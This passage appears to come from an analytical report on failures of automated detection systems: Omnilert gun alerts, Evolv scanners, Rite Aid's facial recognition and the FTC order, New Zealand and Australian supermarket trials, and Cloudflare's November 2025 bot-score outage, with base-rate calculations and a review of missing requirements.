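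The district's reviewers have to check alerts from all the cameras. At 12 alerts a day, with fewer than 1% needing police, they would see one that needed police at most about once every eight days. The rest would show things such as umbrellas and chip bags, so alert fatigue is a risk here too.

Omnilert argues that it should send anything that could be a gun for review, because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. This is a good argument for a low threshold if a false alert only takes up a minute of a reviewer's time, but the harm also depends on what everyone else does with the alert. If someone called the police despite a cancellation once in every 5,000 false alerts, then at 12 false alerts a day it would happen about every 14 months. The district can reduce this risk by improving the software, but sending each alert to fewer people would also reduce it, and is cheaper and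 easier to test.

None of these figures gives the software's sensitivity. Calculating it would require knowing how many guns passed in front of the cameras, including those the software missed.

### The students' lawsuit

The four students sued on 17 November 2026 in Baltimore County Circuit Court. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal, the district's head of school safety and police officers. The students allege negligence, false arrest, false imprisonment and violations of their constitutional rights. They seek damages and an order barring the schools from using Omnilert until the district improves its training and procedures. No court has ruled on the claims.

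Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*, quotes an allegation that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". This seems too strong, since the district had reviewers who cancelled the alert. A more accurate criticism would be that the protocol relied on people who may not have known about it.

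The case could also affect other vendors. *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026) presents it as a test of whether vendors are legally responsible for their products' false alerts. Omnilert can argue that the district corrected the error almost at once and that Omnilert's system sent the correction to every recipient. The students can reply that the company's own staff approved the image and that the alert made the cancellation easy to miss.

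The district and the police declined to comment to WMAR-2 News about the lawsuit, but TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026) reports that the district still supports the system. After the Inspector General's report, the district had defended its "multi-tiered approach" to school safety, which also includes safety staff, police officers and locked entrances.

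Omnilert changed its tone after its first statement, telling WMAR-2 News that what happened to the students "should not have happened" and that it was truly sorry. It still said human review had worked, because the safety staff cancelled the alert within about two minutes, but added that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". Omnilert had left out a similar requirement when it claimed earlier that the system had operated as designed.

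The Inspector General's finding that the system showed no bias is also unlikely to end the argument about race. The Banner reports that the software analyzes objects, not a person's race or gender, but the care-management algorithm was racially biased even though race was not one of its inputs. A gun detector could likewise make more mistakes with darker skin or in certain lighting. Checking for this would require comparing how often the cameras falsely flag students of different races who spend the same amount of time in view. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for Baltimore County.

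Allen's grandfather has also asked whether the principal would have contacted the police if the students had been white, which can't be determined from the software's design.

### The gun that the cameras missed

On 22 January 2025, nine months before the Kenwood incident, Omnilert's software was running at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, but failed to raise an alert about a real gun. A 17-year-old student walked from a restroom to the cafeteria and fired ten shots in 17 seconds. He killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then killed himself.

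Omnilert's chief executive said the gun was not visible because of where the student was standing, and that the system had not failed to recognise it. A spokesperson later told CBS News no vision-based system could have detected it. The company was more precise in Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, saying that the location had cameras but that the student had not shown the gun in view of any camera "running visual gun detection".

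This leaves open whether a camera without the software could have captured the gun. Omnilert told Undark that it has since advised schools to turn on detection for all eligible cameras where feasible. That advice would not have helped if the gun was hidden from every camera, but it suggests that the company saw gaps in coverage as a problem.

Camera coverage is a domain assumption, in the sense used in the first section. Even if the software detects every gun in the footage it receives, it protects students only if an attacker's gun is visible to a camera running the software, and early enough for people to review the alert and respond. At Kenwood, the district's reviewers took one to two minutes to decide about a single image. At that speed, an alert sent at the time of the first shot at Antioch would still have been under review when the shooting ended.

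In May 2026, a student whose arm was grazed by a bullet sued Omnilert and System Integrations, which installed the system. He alleges that Omnilert failed to properly disclose how much its product depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and the weapon's visibility. According to Futurism, a technology news site, the complaint quotes marketing that promised "unparalleled reliability" and detection "before a shot is fired". It also quotes a claim that gun detection could have mitigated or prevented the 2018 shooting in Parkland, Florida, which killed 17 people.

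Omnilert's visibility argument is a fair defence of its image recognition but a weaker defence of these promises, because a school that pays for detection before the first shot needs it to work in its own corridors with its own cameras. Someone could have tested this by carrying a replica gun through the building on a day without students and recording where the system gave no alert.

Critics of the school told Undark that ordinary metal detectors would probably have found the gun. David Riedman, who maintains a database of school shootings, doubts that schools need faster alerts, an objection that would apply even if the cameras never missed a gun. He told reporters that he had never seen a school shooting "where there was a lack of notification", and suggested spending the money on counsellors.

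### Evolv and the Federal Trade Commission

A walk-through scanner avoids the problem of hidden guns because everyone entering has to pass through it, but it still has to distinguish a weapon from everything else in a student's bag. In 2022, a student in Utica, New York, brought a hunting knife to school in his backpack, passed through an Evolv scanner and later stabbed a classmate, according to police. The school replaced the scanners with traditional metal detectors, and the victim sued Evolv, the city and the school district.

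The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had earlier taken action over Rite Aid's facial recognition, cited the Utica case in a complaint alleging that Evolv had advertised its scanners deceptively. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* quotes an allegation that the scanners had missed weapons in several schools while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles.

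Evolv settled with the FTC in November 2024. The settlement bars it from making unsupported claims about its products and required it to give schools the option of cancelling their contracts. The FTC had objected to what Evolv told its customers, but the settlement did not establish whether those claims were true or how many weapons the scanners miss.

The scanners do find some weapons. Police arrested a student after a scan led to a loaded gun in his backpack, according to Undark. But that case and the missed knife in Utica don't establish how often the scanners detect weapons.

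### A year of alerts and no weapons

Baltimore City, a separate school district from Baltimore County, uses Evolv scanners in 27 high schools. Its board approved more than $5 million for the system. Officials told a city council committee that the scanners process 14,000 entries each morning and that about 30% trigger an alert. Nearly all alerts come from things like laptops, cans and drink containers. The scanners found no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one.

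Thirty per cent of 14,000 is 4,200 alerts each morning, or about 156 per school. Over a 180-day school year, that is 756,000 false alerts. If each search takes 30 seconds, staff across the 27 schools spend a combined 35 hours searching students every morning.

The district's chief of staff said the system "seems to be serving as a deterrent", since it was not finding many weapons. That may be the reason, but it is also possible that few students would have brought weapons anyway, that students brought them in through another door, or that the scanners missed them. A guard could also miss a weapon after an alert, by finding a laptop in the bag, assuming it caused the alert, and not looking for the knife underneath.

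The arithmetic shows how little a year without a find can establish. If students carry N weapons through the scanners and the scanner and search together catch each one with probability s, the chance of finding none is

(1 − s)^N

This assumes that each weapon has the same, independent chance of being caught.

| Weapons carried through in a year | Chance of no finds if the school catches 90% | If it catches 50% | If it catches 10% |
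|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 10 | Almost 0 | 0.1% | 35% |
| 30 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 4% |

If the scanners work well, a year without finds makes it unlikely that students carried many weapons through them. But the same result could come from a school with no weapons or from one where ten got past a system that catches only one in ten. Nobody can calculate the scanners' sensitivity from these figures, because the number of weapons is unknown.

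A school district could measure its weapon detection rate without much difficulty. Staff could carry test weapons through the scanners in ordinary school bags, without telling the people doing the searches. If the searchers found 59 out of 59, the district could be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of weapons like those. It would need separate tests for guns and small knives, and would have to repeat them after changing the sensitivity setting.

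To measure deterrence, the district would need different evidence. It could count the weapons that staff find inside schools by other means, before and after it installs the scanners, and compare the change with the change at similar schools that don't have them. It could also install scanners at different schools in different years to help separate their effect from a general rise or fall in violence. Even then, serious attacks are so rare that a single district could probably learn only whether students carry fewer weapons, not whether the scanners prevent shootings.

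Research on camera systems has the same gap. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that gun-detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that nobody yet knows how well they perform in the real world.

### Which requirements failed

Under the district's rule, nobody was to take further action on a cancelled alert. If the rule was in force before the Kenwood incident, as the district's account implies, the district's timeline shows that staff violated it. Because training records are missing, the district also can't show that it had confirmed principals knew the rule.

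No public document from before the incident requires an alert to show its current status to anyone who opens it, or requires police to check that status before responding. The move from text messages to the app may meet the first requirement, but someone should test the app on a phone with the picture enlarged.

Omnilert advertised gun detection before the first shot, but a school could rely on this only if its camera coverage was adequate. Nobody appears to have tested the coverage at Antioch before the shooting, when it proved inadequate, whatever the courts decide about the company's responsibility.

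Evolv's ability to find weapons has also not been verified in Baltimore City's schools. If the police account of the Utica stabbing is correct, the scanner there failed to meet the requirement at least once. Neither Baltimore district appears to have published a limit on false alarms, so there is no agreed standard for judging whether 4,200 searches a morning or 12 false gun alerts a day would be too many.

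## Rite Aid's facial recognition for spotting shoplifters

Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used software to compare shoppers' faces on store cameras with photographs of suspected shoplifters and other "persons of interest". When the software reported a match, staff might follow the shopper, ask them to leave or call the police. The FTC, the US regulator that later brought the Evolv case, said Rite Aid used the system in hundreds of stores from October 2012 to July 2020, according to WHYY's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*.

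Most public information about the system comes from a complaint the FTC (2023) filed in federal court that December. The complaint quotes internal records and messages, but Rite Aid disputed the allegations and no court ruled on them.

### From a suspect's photograph to an alert

Staff first enrolled a person by adding their photograph to a watchlist. They took the picture from security footage or the facial recognition cameras, or used a phone, and sometimes they photographed a driver's licence or an image on a video monitor. An entry could also include the person's name, year of birth and alleged offence. The FTC says Rite Aid trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". The company enrolled at least tens of thousands of people and generally kept their pictures indefinitely.

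Rite Aid then used cameras to try to capture the face of everyone who came in. Software of this kind typically uses a learned model to turn a face into a list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. Rite Aid's software compared each shopper with the watchlist and gave possible matches a confidence score. Staff got an alert on their phones if a score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors. As with the sepsis alerts, a higher threshold means fewer false matches but more missed matches.

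The alert showed both pictures and an instruction. For most entries, the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. Other entries told staff to observe the person, escort them to the pharmacy or call 911 straight away. Rite Aid told staff to act only if they believed the match was right, but the alerts generally left out the score, so a match that had barely passed the threshold looked the same as a near-certain one.

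### Why a longer watchlist means more false matches

A phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner compares one face with one stored face. A watchlist search compares each shopper with everyone on the list, and every comparison is another chance to make a mistake. If V people who are not on the list visit in a day, the list has W faces, and each comparison has a probability f of producing a false match, then

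expected false matches per day = V × W × f

Suppose f is one in ten million, which sounds superb. The table uses invented numbers of shoppers and stores.

| Faces on the watchlist | Chance that an innocent visitor triggers a match | False matches a day in one store (1,000 visitors) | False matches a day in 200 such stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 20 |
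| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 200 |
| 50,000 | 1 in 200 | 5 | 1,000 |

Testers call the chance in the second column the false positive identification rate. NPL's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*, a British test of a police system, measured this rate at a range of thresholds and with watchlists of up to 180,000 images. A shop can learn little from a vendor's error rate without knowing the threshold and watchlist size used to measure it. In the table, the rate is a thousand times higher in the bottom row than in the top row, although the software is the same.

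A longer list can also include many people who will never visit the store. Suppose a store's list has 50 local people who together make one visit a day, and the software recognises them 80% of the time. The store gets 0.8 true alerts a day, and 99% of its alerts are true. If it adds 49,950 people from other cities, it gets almost no more true alerts but about five false ones a day, so only 14% of its alerts are true. Rite Aid's software compared shoppers with people enrolled in distant stores, and the FTC says employees complained about the false matches this caused.

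### One photograph, 900 alerts

The FTC's examples suggest that a few bad photographs caused a large share of the false matches, although the formula assumes that every photograph is equally likely to cause one. In one five-day period, a single entry produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores, from Seattle to Norfolk, Virginia. Staff asked some of the shoppers who triggered the alerts to leave.

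Another photograph, which a store in the Bronx uploaded on 16 May 2020, had produced over 1,000 alerts by July. More than 99% of them came from stores in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of the alerts, always as "Bad Match". According to the complaint, this one entry produced nearly 5% of all Rite Aid's alerts in the period, which implies a total above 20,000 in at most eleven weeks. The 130 stores in the earlier example were a majority of those using the technology, so there can't have been many more than 260, and stores must have averaged roughly one alert a day or more.

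Between December 2019 and July 2020, the software issued over 5,000 alerts more than 100 miles from the store that had enrolled the person. Some of these matches could have been correct, since shoplifters can travel, but more than 2,000 alerts occurred so soon before or after a distant alert for the same entry that one person could not plausibly have caused both. One photograph from Los Angeles matched shoppers in New York and Philadelphia over 30 times, each time within 24 hours of a match in California. One person is very unlikely to have made that trip so often. A simple rule comparing the times and places of alerts would have caught many of these errors without better face recognition.

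These examples show that false matches were common, but the FTC couldn't give an overall rate because staff had recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of the alerts in those months. Much of the period fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many shoppers wore masks, so it may not be typical of the previous seven years.

### What the FTC alleged was missing

The complaint describes Rite Aid's conduct mostly as a series of things it failed to do:

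- Rite Aid did not test the software's accuracy before using it, ask either vendor for test results, or measure false matches during its pilot. The first vendor's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. The second vendor's alerts warned of a "PROBABLE match".
- It accepted poor photographs. Its own rules called for even lighting, both ears in view, no glasses and a neutral expression. An employee told a vendor that most images from the recognition cameras were inadequate, partly because many of the crimes happened at night, when the pictures were worst. An executive reported that one photograph had caused "dozens of false alerts" on the day of its upload. That entry told staff to contact the police.
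- It gave staff little training. The policy was one to two hours, largely on how to use the app and enrol people, and in nearly all cases Rite Aid had no record that an employee had completed it. Nobody taught staff how to judge whether two pictures showed the same face.
- It did not track false matches. The first system had no way to record an outcome. The second had one, and Rite Aid's policy required staff to use it for every alert, but the company did not enforce this.
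- It never checked whether errors differed by race or sex, or whether its choice of stores exposed some groups to more of them. About 80% of all Rite Aid stores were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they were not.

An internal presentation that argued for expanding the programme listed only one risk, "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance". The FTC alleges that false matches harmed shoppers. In one store, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl, and her mother missed work because the girl was so upset. In another, staff called the police and asked a Black woman to leave after the software matched her to a photograph that employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair".

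That case also shows how little protection the human check gave, since staff could see both pictures. Staff were supposed to call out the enrolled person's name before asking them to leave. But by July 2020 most entries had no name, and staff recorded asking people to leave thousands of times because of nameless entries. When an alert's instruction was to observe a shopper or offer customer service, staff recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing them.

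The evidence of unequal accuracy is less direct. Alerts in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group were more likely to have low confidence scores, as were alerts for entries with typically feminine names. Low-scoring alerts were more often false. This suggests that some groups had more false matches, but a shopper's race can't be inferred from the store's location, and a low score doesn't prove that a match was false. Rite Aid could have settled the question by counting false matches by group, but the FTC says the company never did.

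### Rite Aid's reply

Rite Aid said it was pleased to settle but "fundamentally" disagreed with the facial recognition allegations. The company said it had piloted the system in a limited number of stores and had stopped using it more than three years earlier, before the FTC's investigation began.

Rite Aid did stop using facial recognition in July 2020, well before the complaint. "Pilot" is harder to reconcile with the FTC's account, in which a pilot in a few stores led to a wider rollout that lasted for years and included a change of vendor. "Limited" and "hundreds" may describe the same number, since a small share of Rite Aid's stores could still be more than a hundred. The statement included no accuracy test or false-match rate of the company's own, either of which would have been a stronger answer.

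### Requirements written after the event

On 23 February 2024 a federal judge signed the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), in which Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order banned the company from using facial recognition in its shops, pharmacies and online stores for five years. The order also required the company to delete the photographs and any models or algorithms derived from them, and to tell other companies that had received them to do the same.

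The order then listed what Rite Aid would have to do if it used such a system again after the ban. It applied the same conditions to other biometric surveillance, such as recognising people by voice or gait. Read alongside the complaint, the conditions amount to the requirements that the original system should have had about eleven years earlier.

| Alleged failure | Control required for later use |
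|---|---|
| No thought about harm to shoppers | A written risk assessment before use and every year, with a copy to the board |
| No accuracy test | Tests before use and every year, in conditions like those in the stores, with results compared by race, sex, age and disability |
| Poor photographs | Written and enforced quality standards, and a monthly review to remove photographs linked to two or more false matches |
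| Enrolling as many people as possible and keeping them indefinitely | A reasonable basis for each entry, and normally deletion within five years |
| Little training | Yearly training on comparing faces, human bias and the system's limits, and removal of operators who break the rules |
| No record of outcomes | A record for every alert of whether it was wrong and what staff did |
| Secrecy (Rite Aid told staff not to reveal the system) | Public notices, written notice to people enrolled or acted against unless safety prevented it, and investigation of every complaint |

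The testing clause is the most useful for anyone writing requirements. It requires tests that include the staff's role and check matches against other evidence, such as an identity document, so a vendor's score on clean photographs wouldn't be enough.

Some of the controls are weaker than they look. The order sets no maximum rate of false matches. It requires scientific evidence that matches are "likely to be accurate". A system with four false alerts in ten might meet that standard, although another clause forbids use that leaves a risk of substantial harm. The required monthly review could also be too slow. With only monthly reviews, the photograph that caused 900 alerts in five days might have stayed on the list for weeks.

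Rite Aid closed before anyone could learn how well the controls would work there. The company had filed for bankruptcy in October 2023, two months before the complaint. It emerged as a private company in September 2024 and filed again in May 2025 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Its last 89 stores closed that October (Bacon, 2025, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*), more than three years before the ban would have ended.

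### A supermarket trial that the regulator approved

Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket company, put many similar controls in place before it tried facial recognition in 25 stores from 8 February to 7 September 2024. The country's Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, ran an inquiry alongside the trial and found in 2025 that it had complied with the Privacy Act.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced* lists the main safeguards. Stores limited their watchlists to people aged 18 or over who had behaved in seriously harmful ways, especially violently. They did not share these lists. Two trained staff had to verify each match, and the software deleted the faces of people who didn't match. During the trial the company raised the match threshold from 90% to 92.5%.

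The system made 225,972,004 face scans, including repeat scans of the same people, and raised 1,742 alerts. That is one alert per store every three days, compared with at least about one a day at Rite Aid in 2020. Staff confirmed 1,208 of the alerts, or 69%. This is a far higher share of apparently true alerts than for the sepsis model or the gun-detecting cameras. The short, unshared watchlists probably helped, for the reason given in the worked example. But "confirmed" means only that staff agreed with the software, and they could have been wrong.

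The reported number of mistakes depends on who counts them and how. According to Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial*, the company reported one case of mistaken identity in 1,747 alerts. The consumer group counted five among the roughly 875 people staff approached, or one in 175. Approaches are the better denominator for the risk of confronting the wrong person, because staff dismiss some alerts without approaching anyone.

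*Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, by Sagen, a critic of the trial, draws higher numbers from the full inquiry report, with an estimate of up to 13 cases in which staff approached someone without the double check or learned afterwards that they had the wrong person. In another 104 cases, the stores' notes were too poor to tell what had happened. Sagen treats all 117 as potential failures. Most of them may have been handled correctly, but the notes are too poor to show it. She also cites the report's finding that the company should have checked for low-quality watchlist images before the trial, and that its failure to do so contributed to a serious misidentification. Even this closely supervised trial repeated two of the faults alleged at Rite Aid, though on a much smaller scale.

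Webster concluded that the technology had reduced harmful behaviour, particularly serious violence. The evidence for this is weaker than a comparison with similar stores would have provided. According to Sagen, the stores without facial recognition stopped reporting regularly, so the evaluation relied more on changes over time. Webster also warned that the software came from overseas and had not been trained on New Zealand's population, and he asked the company to monitor how skin tone affected its accuracy.

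The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* approves only the trial as the company ran it. Other shops may still rely on the result, and Biometric Update's *Foodstuffs releases privacy assessment for FRT trial in NZ grocery stores* reports that the separate South Island company cited the earlier trial's effectiveness when justifying its own. The South Island company would need to show that its watchlists, threshold and staff checks were at least as good as those in the earlier trial.

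### Permission to scan faces in Australia

Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, used facial recognition in more than 60 stores between 2018 and 2021 to identify people it considered high-risk. The country's Privacy Commissioner ruled in 2024 that this broke the law. In February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal overturned a key part of that decision. *Facial recognition technology on trial*, a summary by the law firm Gadens, explains that Bunnings was allowed to collect facial data without consent because it had evidence of repeated violence, threats and serious theft.

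The tribunal still found fault with how Bunnings had introduced the system. Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, says the tribunal upheld findings that Bunnings had not told customers properly and that it should have completed a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment. The ruling was about privacy law, so it doesn't establish how often the software picked out the wrong person, or whether it could recognise violent offenders, even if Bunnings had a good reason to look for them.

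### What Rite Aid had written down

According to the FTC, Rite Aid broke its own rules for photographs, training and recording outcomes. The company's records, it says, either showed staff breaking these rules or contained no evidence that staff had followed them. This evidence is fairly strong because much of it comes from Rite Aid's own data, but the FTC's account remains an allegation.

Rite Aid appears to have set no limit on false matches and no requirement that the system work equally well for different groups. The FTC had access to internal documents and reported finding neither, which is stronger evidence than an outsider's failure to find them in public records. Rite Aid also did not require staff to check a shopper's identity document before making them leave.

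The claim that the software could recognise the people on the watchlist was unverified, and both vendors had declined to guarantee it. That claim depended on the domain assumptions that the photographs were clear enough and that staff with an hour or two of training could spot a wrong match. Rite Aid had evidence against both assumptions while the system was running. The system's benefit to the company is also unknown, because there is no public measurement of whether it reduced theft.

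## Cloudflare's bot detection and the outage of November 2025

Website operators can't see their visitors, only the requests they send to fetch a page or submit a form. Many requests come from automated programs called bots. Search engines use bots to index pages, and criminals use them to try out stolen passwords. Cloudflare, an American company, carries traffic between visitors and websites and sells its customers a score for how likely each request is to come from a bot.

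On 18 November 2025, an update to the scoring system stopped much of Cloudflare's network from delivering web pages. International Business Times' *Cloudflare Down?* (2026) cites estimates that about 20% of websites rely on the company, and lists X, OpenAI and Spotify among the services affected.

Most of what outsiders know comes from *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, a post-mortem by Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince (2025), which traces the failure to a database permission. ThousandEyes (2025), a company that tracks internet outages, independently recorded server errors from about 11:30 UTC and found that they occurred when the bot-detection feature tried to evaluate requests. This supports part of Prince's account, but only Cloudflare could see what had happened inside its database.

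### A score for every request

*Bot scores*, Cloudflare's current documentation for the product, describes a scale from 1 to 99. A score of 1 means Cloudflare is quite certain that a program sent the request, and 99 means it is quite certain that a person did. A database of known malicious patterns catches the obvious bots. A learned model produces most of the other scores by estimating the probability that the visitor is human. Its inputs, called features, include details the browser sends with each request and the visitor's behavior during a session.

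Customers decide what to do with the scores. Cloudflare labels scores of 2 to 29 "likely automated", so a shop might write a rule that blocks every request that scores below 30.

The servers also needed a feature file, which in November 2025 listed the features to use. A database query generated the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare then sent it to its entire network. Prince explains that the company needs rapid updates because attackers change their tactics quickly. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan for preventing further outages, a configuration change reaches 90% of the company's servers within seconds. But new versions of its software went first to employees and then to a growing share of customers, and a problem at any stage could trigger an automatic reversal.

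### From a database permission to a crash

Cloudflare kept the list of features in ClickHouse, database software that spreads its data over many machines. The query retrieved the name and type of every column in one table, and each column became a feature. The table existed under two database names. One, "default", gave access to the data on all the machines, and the other, "r0", contained the underlying tables on each machine. Until that day, users who asked for a list of columns saw only those under "default", so the query worked without specifying a database.

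At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare began to let users see the columns under "r0" as well. The change was part of work to apply limits and access rights to individual users, so that one person's bad query wouldn't affect everyone else. As a result, the query now returned columns from both databases. If the table had contained only "browser type" and "session length", the feature file would have grown from two rows to four, with each feature listed twice.

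The file went to Cloudflare's proxy, the software that handles each request on its way to a customer's website. To run faster, the proxy reserved memory in advance for up to 200 features, well above the roughly 60 that the model used. When a file with more than 200 arrived, the proxy detected the problem and produced an error, but the surrounding code did not handle it. That code used "unwrap", a command that halts the program if an operation has failed, so visitors got an error page.

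Prince writes that the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features gives only 120, well under the limit of 200. Exceeding the limit would take more than a threefold increase. Perhaps the table had more columns than the model used, but he doesn't explain the discrepancy in the post-mortem.

### Three hours of diagnosis

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Cloudflare changes the database permissions |
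| 11:28 | The first errors appear in customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 11:35 | Staff open an incident call |
| 13:05 | Staff route two affected services around the failing proxy |
| 13:37 | Staff, now confident that the feature file is the trigger, work on restoring an old one |
| 14:24 | Staff stop the creation of new files and finish testing the old one |
| 14:30 | The old file reaches the whole network and most services recover |
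| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

Cloudflare's accounts differ on when the outage began and how long it lasted. Prince puts the start at 11:20 in his introduction and at 11:28 in his timeline. The later plan gives a duration of about two hours and ten minutes, although 11:28 to 14:30 is just over three hours.

The fault was hard to find partly because it was intermittent at first. Cloudflare was changing the permissions gradually across the database cluster, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. The network could therefore fail, recover five minutes later when a good file arrived, and then fail again. Once the whole cluster had the new permissions, every file was bad and the errors became constant.

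A gradual rollout normally limits the damage from a mistake, but this one didn't because a single updated part of the database could generate the file for every server in the world. The gradual rollout also made the cause harder to recognise, because the system recovered at times and internal faults don't usually repair themselves.

Attacks, on the other hand, often come in waves, and Cloudflare had recently dealt with a series of very large ones from Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices that floods its targets with traffic. Then Cloudflare's public status page went down too. Another provider hosted the page, and it shared no systems with Cloudflare, so some staff thought an attacker was targeting both. The timing was a coincidence. Their suspicion was reasonable given what they could see, but a proxy error message such as "feature file rejected, too many features" would probably have ended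 it quickly.

The first clear symptom also misled staff. Workers KV, a storage service that other Cloudflare products depend on, was returning errors, and staff spent the first hour and a half trying to repair it by limiting accounts and redirecting traffic. It was failing only because its requests went through the broken proxy.

To restore service, staff stopped the creation of new files, put an earlier file into the distribution queue by hand and restarted the proxy. In the meantime, customers who weren't already logged in to Cloudflare's control panel couldn't change their settings, because the login page used Turnstile, the company's own test for telling people from bots, which was down. Cloudflare's security systems also blocked some staff from the tools they needed.

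### The older proxy and the score of zero

Cloudflare was also moving its customers to a new proxy. Customers on the new proxy got the error pages. The older proxy kept running when it received the bad file, but gave every request a bot score of zero.

According to the current documentation, a score of zero means that the system did not evaluate the request, and customers shouldn't take it as a sign that the visitor is safe or human. But zero is below 1, at the bot end of the scale, so a rule that blocks every score under 30 also blocks zero. Prince writes that customers with rules to block bots "would have seen large numbers of false positives", and that those who didn't use the score in their rules were unaffected.

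Suppose a shop receives 10,000 requests in an hour, 3,000 of them from bots, and blocks every request with a score below 30. If every score is zero, the rule blocks all 10,000. Its sensitivity is 100% because it stops every bot, but its specificity is 0%. Its positive predictive value is 30%, the same as the base rate, so 7,000 of the blocked requests came from people. Prince's chart of the outage counts server errors, which do not include requests blocked by customers' rules. He does not say how many people the zero scores kept out.

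Another shop might have written its rule to block scores from 1 to 29. The two rules normally do the same thing, because evaluated requests never score zero. On 18 November, the second shop would have let everyone in, including bots. Neither shop would have chosen this behaviour deliberately, because customers can ordinarily use the scores without considering what happens when there isn't one. If the interface had returned "no score" as a separate value and required customers to specify how each rule should handle it, both shops would have had to decide.

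### Failing open and failing closed

A security monitor fails open if it lets everything through when it stops working, and fails closed if it lets nothing through. The Surfing Complexity blog post *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) uses the choice between the two as an example of the trade-off between security and reliability.

Two other Cloudflare products show why some systems should fail closed and others should fail open. Access checks the identity of people who log in to a company's internal applications. During the outage, most new logins ended at an error page, although people who were already logged in could keep working. This was inconvenient, but nobody got into an application without passing an identity check, so failing closed was right. Email Security lost one of its sources of information about senders, which made its spam detection less accurate, but it kept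 delivering mail and Cloudflare observed no critical harm to customers. Failing open was right in this case because stopping everyone's email would have been much worse than letting some extra spam through.

For bot detection, the better choice depends on the website. If b is the share of requests that come from bots, C_bot the cost of letting one in and C_human the cost of turning a person away, then failing closed does less harm only when

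b × C_bot > (1 − b) × C_human

If bots make up 30% of traffic, failing closed is better only when letting in a bot does more than 2.3 times as much harm as turning away a person. A newspaper loses little when a bot copies an article, so it should fail open. A ticket seller might prefer closing for an hour to letting bots buy every ticket to a concert. The better choice can also change during an outage, because b will rise if attackers notice that the filter is off.

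The feature file had an easier solution, which Cloudflare calls failing "stale". The servers could have ignored the new file and kept using the previous one, which was only minutes old. Cloudflare estimates in its plan that, at worst, its models would have lost their real-time fine-tuning. An old file becomes less useful as bots change, so this approach needs an alarm and probably an age limit. Otherwise the servers could run on an outdated file for months without anyone noticing.

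The same question applies to security monitoring in buildings. If gun-detection software crashes, the school doors still open and the cameras still record, so the system fails open. Staff may still believe the software is working unless they are alerted that it has stopped.

### An ordinary software fault?

This case may not belong with the others. Nobody has reported that the model mistook a person for a bot. A program crashed because a file was too big, which could have happened whatever the file contained.

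Cloudflare's next outage, on 5 December, strengthens this objection. Staff turned off an internal testing tool while trying to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability, and the change reached every server within seconds (Cloudflare, 2025). Part of the older proxy then tried to read an object that didn't exist, and customers accounting for about 28% of the company's web traffic got errors for about 25 minutes. No learned model was at fault, and the bug had been in the code for years. Cloudflare later attributed both outages to code written as if its inputs would always be valid.

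The objection is right about the cause, and good ordinary engineering would have prevented the crash. But customers buy scores, and a model can't produce them without its features. Cloudflare also treats the file as part of the learned system, calling the November change "an automatic update to our Bot Management classifier" in its plan. The company was sending a new file to every server every five minutes, without the caution it applied to software, to keep its bot detection up to date.

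A feature file also has to meet conditions that an ordinary list doesn't. The model needs each feature to mean what it meant in training, and a feature that appears twice could change the scores. If the file really had grown from 60 rows to 120, it would have passed under the limit of 200 and the proxy might have loaded it. Prince doesn't say what the model would have done with the duplicates. It might have ignored them, or it might have produced slightly wrong scores for weeks, which would have been much harder to notice than a crash. (Data preparation caused a quiet error of this sort in the cancer microbiome study discussed later.)

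Finding these problems required testing the whole path from the database to the bot score. Even thorough tests of the model's accuracy on held-out data would not have revealed them.

### What Cloudflare promised and what it finished

Prince listed four repairs on the day of the outage. On 19 December Cloudflare made the wider work its top priority and set a deadline of the end of March 2026. It announced on 1 May that it had finished.

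| Promise in November 2025 | Reported in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Check files that Cloudflare generates as strictly as files from users | Services must check that the systems supplying them are in an expected state, and servers reject data they can't read |
| Add more global "kill switches" for turning features off | Not mentioned |
| Stop error reports from overwhelming the servers | Not mentioned |
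| Review how every module of the core proxy fails | Done for products critical to customer traffic, which now keep the last good configuration where possible and otherwise fail open or closed |

Cloudflare may have finished the two missing items, but its announcement should have mentioned them. Error reports had made the November outage worse, because the debugging software used so much processor time that it slowed page delivery. Kill switches can also cause problems. The December outage began when staff, following their standard procedure, used one on a type of rule they had never used it on before.

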